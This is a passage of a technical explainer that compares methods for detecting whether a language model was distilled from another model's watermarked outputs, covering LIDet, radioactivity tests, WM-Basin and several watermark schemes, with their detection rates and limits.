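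More data also helps only if enough of it is watermarked. When Chang and colleagues replaced some of the watermarked answers in a training set with the same number of clean ones, their detector did no better than chance if 10 per cent or less of the set was watermarked. It found more than 90 per cent of the models once the share reached 75 per cent. In the LIDet experiment, any training set that contained watermarked answers consisted entirely of them. A developer that mixes answers from several models with its own data would be harder to catch.

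Further training on clean text can weaken the trace too. With a window of one token, the token-counting test detected about half of the models that Chang and colleagues trained on watermarked answers. It detected 34 per cent after more fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics and 15 per cent after more fine-tuning on general reasoning.

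## How does LIDet relate to research on watermark radioactivity?

LIDet belongs to a line of research that began with images. In 2020, Sablayrolles and colleagues altered training images so that any classifier trained on them would carry a detectable trace, and they called such data radioactive. Sander and colleagues extended the idea to language models and defined it formally. For example, a source model is 10⁻⁵-radioactive for a given test if the test can reject, with a p-value below 10⁻⁵, the hypothesis that a suspect model never trained on the source model's outputs. They define radioactivity for a set of texts in the same way. Because the definition depends on the test, the same watermark can be strongly radioactive for one test and undetectable for another.

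### Four kinds of access

Sander and colleagues distinguish four situations, based on the owner's access to the suspect model and knowledge of its training data. The model's weights may be open, which lets the owner see the model's most likely token at every position, or the owner may get only text from an API. The owner may have kept every answer it gave the suspect's developer, or may not know which answers the developer used.

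"Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive" uses Llama-2-chat-7B in its main experiment to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The watermark is KGW with n = 2 and otherwise the same settings as LIDet (γ0 = 0.25 and δ = 3). The paper then fine-tunes Llama-1-7B on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked pairs.

| Access to the suspect | Training data | Watermarked share | p-value |
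|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Known | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Text only | Known | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Open weights | Unknown | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Text only | Unknown | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The last row matches LIDet's situation. The 10 per cent share amounts to about 10,000 watermarked pairs, twice the number of answers each LIDet suspect trained on. Detection was also stronger when people, rather than a model, had written the other pairs. With open weights and a 10 per cent watermarked share, the typical p-value was 10⁻³² with human text and 10⁻¹⁵ with model text. Sander and colleagues suspect that human text shares fewer token sequences with the watermarked answers and so interferes less with what the student learns from them.

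With open weights, the owner can run watermarked text from the source model through the suspect model and check whether the suspect's most likely next token is green, without having the suspect generate text. The source model applied its watermark in every window of that text, so the test concentrates on places where the suspect could have learned the watermark.

An owner who can see only the suspect's text can't choose the windows but can ignore the unhelpful ones. Sander and colleagues give the suspect questions written by the source model and count a token only if the window before it is on a list, called a filter. If the training data is known, the filter contains all its windows. Otherwise, the owner generates fresh watermarked text and lists its windows. With known data, the filter lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² after 75,000 tokens. With unknown data, it lowered the p-value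 only modestly in a separate comparison, from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁶. LIDet selects questions rather than tokens. A filter would probably do little for it, because with n = 1 any large sample contains most of the common windows, and with n = 0 there are no windows to select.

### Why a clean model can look guilty

The test also skips repeats, but this was not enough to prevent false positives. The questions came from the watermarked source model, so a clean suspect that repeated part of a question also repeated its green tokens. When Sander and colleagues tested a clean model through its text alone, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰, which an owner would take as near-certain proof of copying. Once they also excluded every window that appeared in the question, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

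LIDet avoids this particular error because its questions come from a public collection without the watermark.

Skipping repeats also lets the owner predict how a clean model should score. Under an ideal hash function, each distinct combination is green with probability γ0 if the suspect wasn't trained on watermarked text. The number of green tokens then follows a binomial distribution, so the owner can calculate an exact p-value without testing any other model. However, Sander and colleagues checked this on only one clean fine-tuned model, varying the keys and texts, whereas the LIDet experiment used 160 clean models. The calculation also averages over random keys, so the p-value can be misleading for an owner with an unlucky key.

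### What LIDet does differently

Both methods can work from text alone without knowledge of the training data, but their experiments differ in almost everything else.

| | LIDet | Radioactivity test (text only, unknown data) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens counted | 20,000 | 600,000, from about 1.5 million generated |
| Watermarked share of training data | 100% | At least 10% for p below 10⁻⁵ |
| Window length | 0 or 1 | 2 |
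| Questions | General | Similar to the training data |
| Expected share of green tokens | Measured in anchor models' answers | The preset ratio, after skipping repeats |

The last row shows why the radioactivity test can use so much more text. Across 600,000 tokens, a surplus of only 0.24 percentage points gives a p-value of 10⁻⁵. LIDet couldn't reliably detect such a small surplus however many tokens it collected, because the anchors' green ratio may differ from a clean suspect's by more than that.

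Chang and colleagues found that even the radioactivity test's detection rate peaked within about the first half-million tokens and then declined as more text was added. The test counts each learned combination of tokens only once, while the suspect model keeps producing new combinations that carry no watermark.

LIDet's approach works with Unigram, for which skipping repeats would discard most of the evidence, but it loses the exact p-value.

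Sander and colleagues also trained their student differently, adjusting all its weights, while the LIDet suspects were trained with LoRA. In an open-weight test over 10,000 tokens, full fine-tuning gave a p-value of about 10⁻³², compared with 10⁻¹¹ for QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory. This supports Zhao and colleagues' expectation that full fine-tuning would make copying easier to detect.

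### Does the earlier test need the right subject?

Zhao and colleagues present LIDet as filling a gap in this research. They object that the radioactivity test assumes access to questions from the same domain as the training data, which an owner may not have. This is a fair description of the main radioactivity experiment. Even when the owner doesn't have the training data, they know it consists of instructions and answers in English, and they generate more text of that kind.

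But Sander and colleagues also tested languages other than that of the watermarked training text. They trained a model on watermarked continuations of English Wikipedia articles, then gave it the openings of Wikipedia articles in five languages and counted 250,000 windows in each. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ for one language, presumably English. For the others it ranged from about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.008, so a trace remained even in the language with the weakest evidence.

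They suggest that an owner who doesn't know the training domain should test several and pool the results with Fisher's method. The method adds up the logarithms of the p-values and calculates how often clean tests would produce a total that large. The pooled p-value for the five languages was below 10⁻⁵⁰. Without the strongest result, it would still be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Pooling is less effective if only one of many domains shows a trace. Suppose an owner tests ten domains and gets a p-value of 10⁻⁵ for one and 0.5 for each of the others. The pooled p-value is about 0.02, which is weak evidence. Pooling also assumes that the tests are independent, so the owner should count each combination in only one domain.

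The objection is therefore too strong, although the language experiment doesn't fully answer it, because all the training data was watermarked and the test prompts were still openings of encyclopedia articles. Zhao and colleagues tested a programming model on everyday questions, which is closer to what an owner would face. No published experiment compares Fisher pooling with LIDet on the same suspect models.

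### Comparing the real key with decoys

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues proposed a detector, WM-Basin, that doesn't count favoured tokens at all. It relies on their finding that training on watermarked answers shifts a model's weights in two ways: in a direction that reflects the task and, more faintly, in a direction that depends on the watermark key. An owner can't see the suspect's weights, so WM-Basin estimates this second direction from the suspect's text:

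1. The owner takes a small clean model, the probe, trains it briefly on about 450 unwatermarked answers from the source model, and freezes it.
2. For each of the suspect's answers, the owner computes a gradient, which is the small change in the probe's weights that would make the probe more likely to write that answer. The average over all answers is a single direction, stored as 8,192 numbers.
3. The source model answers a separate set of questions under the real key and under 999 decoy keys, which are random keys that the owner never used in its service. Averaging 512 gradients per key gives 1,000 more directions.
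4. These directions mostly reflect the subject and format of the answers. The owner therefore removes the 100 main directions in which the answers of 43 clean models vary.
5. The owner measures how closely the rest of the suspect's direction matches that of each key, and ranks the keys.

The p-value is the share of the 1,000 keys, including the real one, that match the suspect at least as well as the real key does. A clean model has no connection to any of the keys, so the real key is equally likely to have any rank. If the real key ranks first, the p-value is 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 decoys.

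LIDet compares the suspect model with other models under the same key, while WM-Basin compares the real key with other keys on the same suspect. WM-Basin therefore doesn't need anchor models whose natural green ratio matches the suspect's. Its weakness is that some keys match clean models unusually often, as the false-alarm rates for individual keys showed.

Repeating LIDet's green-token count under decoy keys would work badly for Unigram, although it would be simpler. If three common tokens each make up 4 per cent of a text, their colours alone make the natural green ratio vary between keys with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The Unigram model tested on general questions had a surplus of about 4.6 points over its clean control, so many decoys could score as high by chance. Anchors remove this variation because the common tokens have the same colours in the anchors' answers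 as in the suspect's.

### How well do decoy keys work?

Chang and colleagues compared WM-Basin with token counting, the text-only test of Sander and colleagues, on the same 1,200 mathematics-trained students per window length.

| Students detected | WM-Basin, n = 1 | Token counting, n = 1 | WM-Basin, n = 3 | Token counting, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a 5% false-positive rate | 92% | 71% | 80% | 20% |
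| At a 0.1% false-positive rate | 79% | 29% | 45% | 1.3% |

The difference is largest in the cases where detection is hardest. LIDet's false-alarm rate of almost 9 per cent is much closer to the rate in the first row than to the rate in the second, so its accuracy is not comparable with the 79 per cent figure.

WM-Basin wasn't better for every kind of student. It missed most of those that had failed to learn the task. Students based on Gemma-2-2B, for example, solved only about 11 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. With n = 1 and a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate, WM-Basin detected 7 per cent of them, while token counting detected 88 per cent. An owner would usually care less about a rival that gained so little from copying.

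The method also depends heavily on asking about the right subject. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate with n = 1, it detected all 100 mathematics-trained suspects on further problems from the same collection, but only 14 per cent on GSM8K, 5 per cent on programming and 1 per cent in general chat, which is the rate expected by chance. Token counting detected more of these suspects on programming and chat, but still few. Chang and colleagues therefore warn that a negative result applies only to the subject tested.

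LIDet probably got much better results on general questions partly because its suspect models trained with a higher learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Their rate was five times that of the students in the WM-Basin experiments, and Sander and colleagues found that a higher learning rate makes the trace considerably stronger. The watermarks also differed, so we can't tell from these results which method works better when the subject is unknown.

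WM-Basin also takes more computation to set up. Preparing the 1,000 keys takes about 450 hours on one graphics processor, and testing each suspect then takes about 1.6 hours. The owner has to generate more than half a million answers from the source model, but can reuse the results for later suspects.

Chang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the text-only test of Sander and colleagues is the only existing one for their setting. They appear to have overlooked LIDet, which also needs only the suspect model's text and assumes no knowledge of its training data. Their results show that WM-Basin improves on one form of token counting, but they don't compare it with LIDet, so the results don't show whether it improves on LIDet too.

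Another possible exception is TRACE, from *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses watermarks to detect, with black-box access, whether a model was trained on a copyrighted dataset. TRACE protects a dataset rather than the outputs of a model's API. If "setting" means distillation from an API, TRACE therefore doesn't contradict the claim, but LIDet does.

### Watermarks that don't favour a fixed list

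A student can also learn a distortion-free watermark, such as Aaronson and Kirchner's. Their scheme uses the key and the preceding window of tokens to assign each candidate token a pseudo-random number R between 0 and 1. The model then picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the token's ordinary probability.

Suppose two words each have a probability of 50 per cent, and their numbers are 0.9 and 0.6. The scheme compares 0.81 with 0.36 and picks the first word. Under another key, it could just as easily pick the second. But the source model's key stays the same, so the scheme picks the first word whenever this window recurs with the same probabilities. A student trained on enough examples can learn this preference.

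Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on watermarked English text and counted 30,000 tokens of each student's output. They found that this scheme was at least as radioactive as KGW:

| Window length | Typical p-value, KGW | Typical p-value, Aaronson and Kirchner |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| n = 2 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| n = 4 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

In 100-token samples of the training text, by contrast, both watermarks were about as easy to detect with n = 4 as with n = 2, which agrees with what Gu and colleagues found.

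More recent watermarks also pass to student models. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) introduced TextSeal, a distortion-free watermark that switches at random between two keys so the same question can get different answers. They used TextSeal, the Aaronson–Kirchner scheme and SynthID-Text to watermark mathematics solutions with n = 3, and trained a student on each set. All three watermarks left a clear trace in the students. For TextSeal, the p-value was 2 × 10⁻⁸⁴, and giving more weight to positions with several plausible tokens lowered it to 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

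This test used the student's open weights and the exact solutions it had trained on, so it shows that the watermark passes to the student, but not that an outsider could detect it. When Chang and colleagues used the same watermark, teacher and base model but only the students' text, token counting detected about 1 per cent of students at n = 3 and a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate, while WM-Basin detected 88 per cent. The text therefore still contains much of the trace that token counting misses. Later training can weaken the trace in the text, even if it remains measurable in the weights.

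For SynthID-Text, Chang and colleagues trained 50 students per window length, n. At the same false-positive rate, WM-Basin detected all of them with n = 1, 98 per cent with n = 2 and 78 per cent with n = 3, while token counting never detected more than 8 per cent. Weighting the tokens raised token counting's best result to 38 per cent. A student could therefore plausibly pick up Claude's version of SynthID-Text, depending on its undisclosed window length.

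LIDet counts green tokens, so it would need changes to test for a watermark that has none. An owner could measure the watermark's own average score in the anchors' answers instead of the green ratio. This seems a natural extension, but Zhao and colleagues did not try it.

In all of these schemes, the trace in a student model is a side effect. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) instead describes a mark designed for a student to learn. An owner would have to adopt this mark specifically to detect copying.
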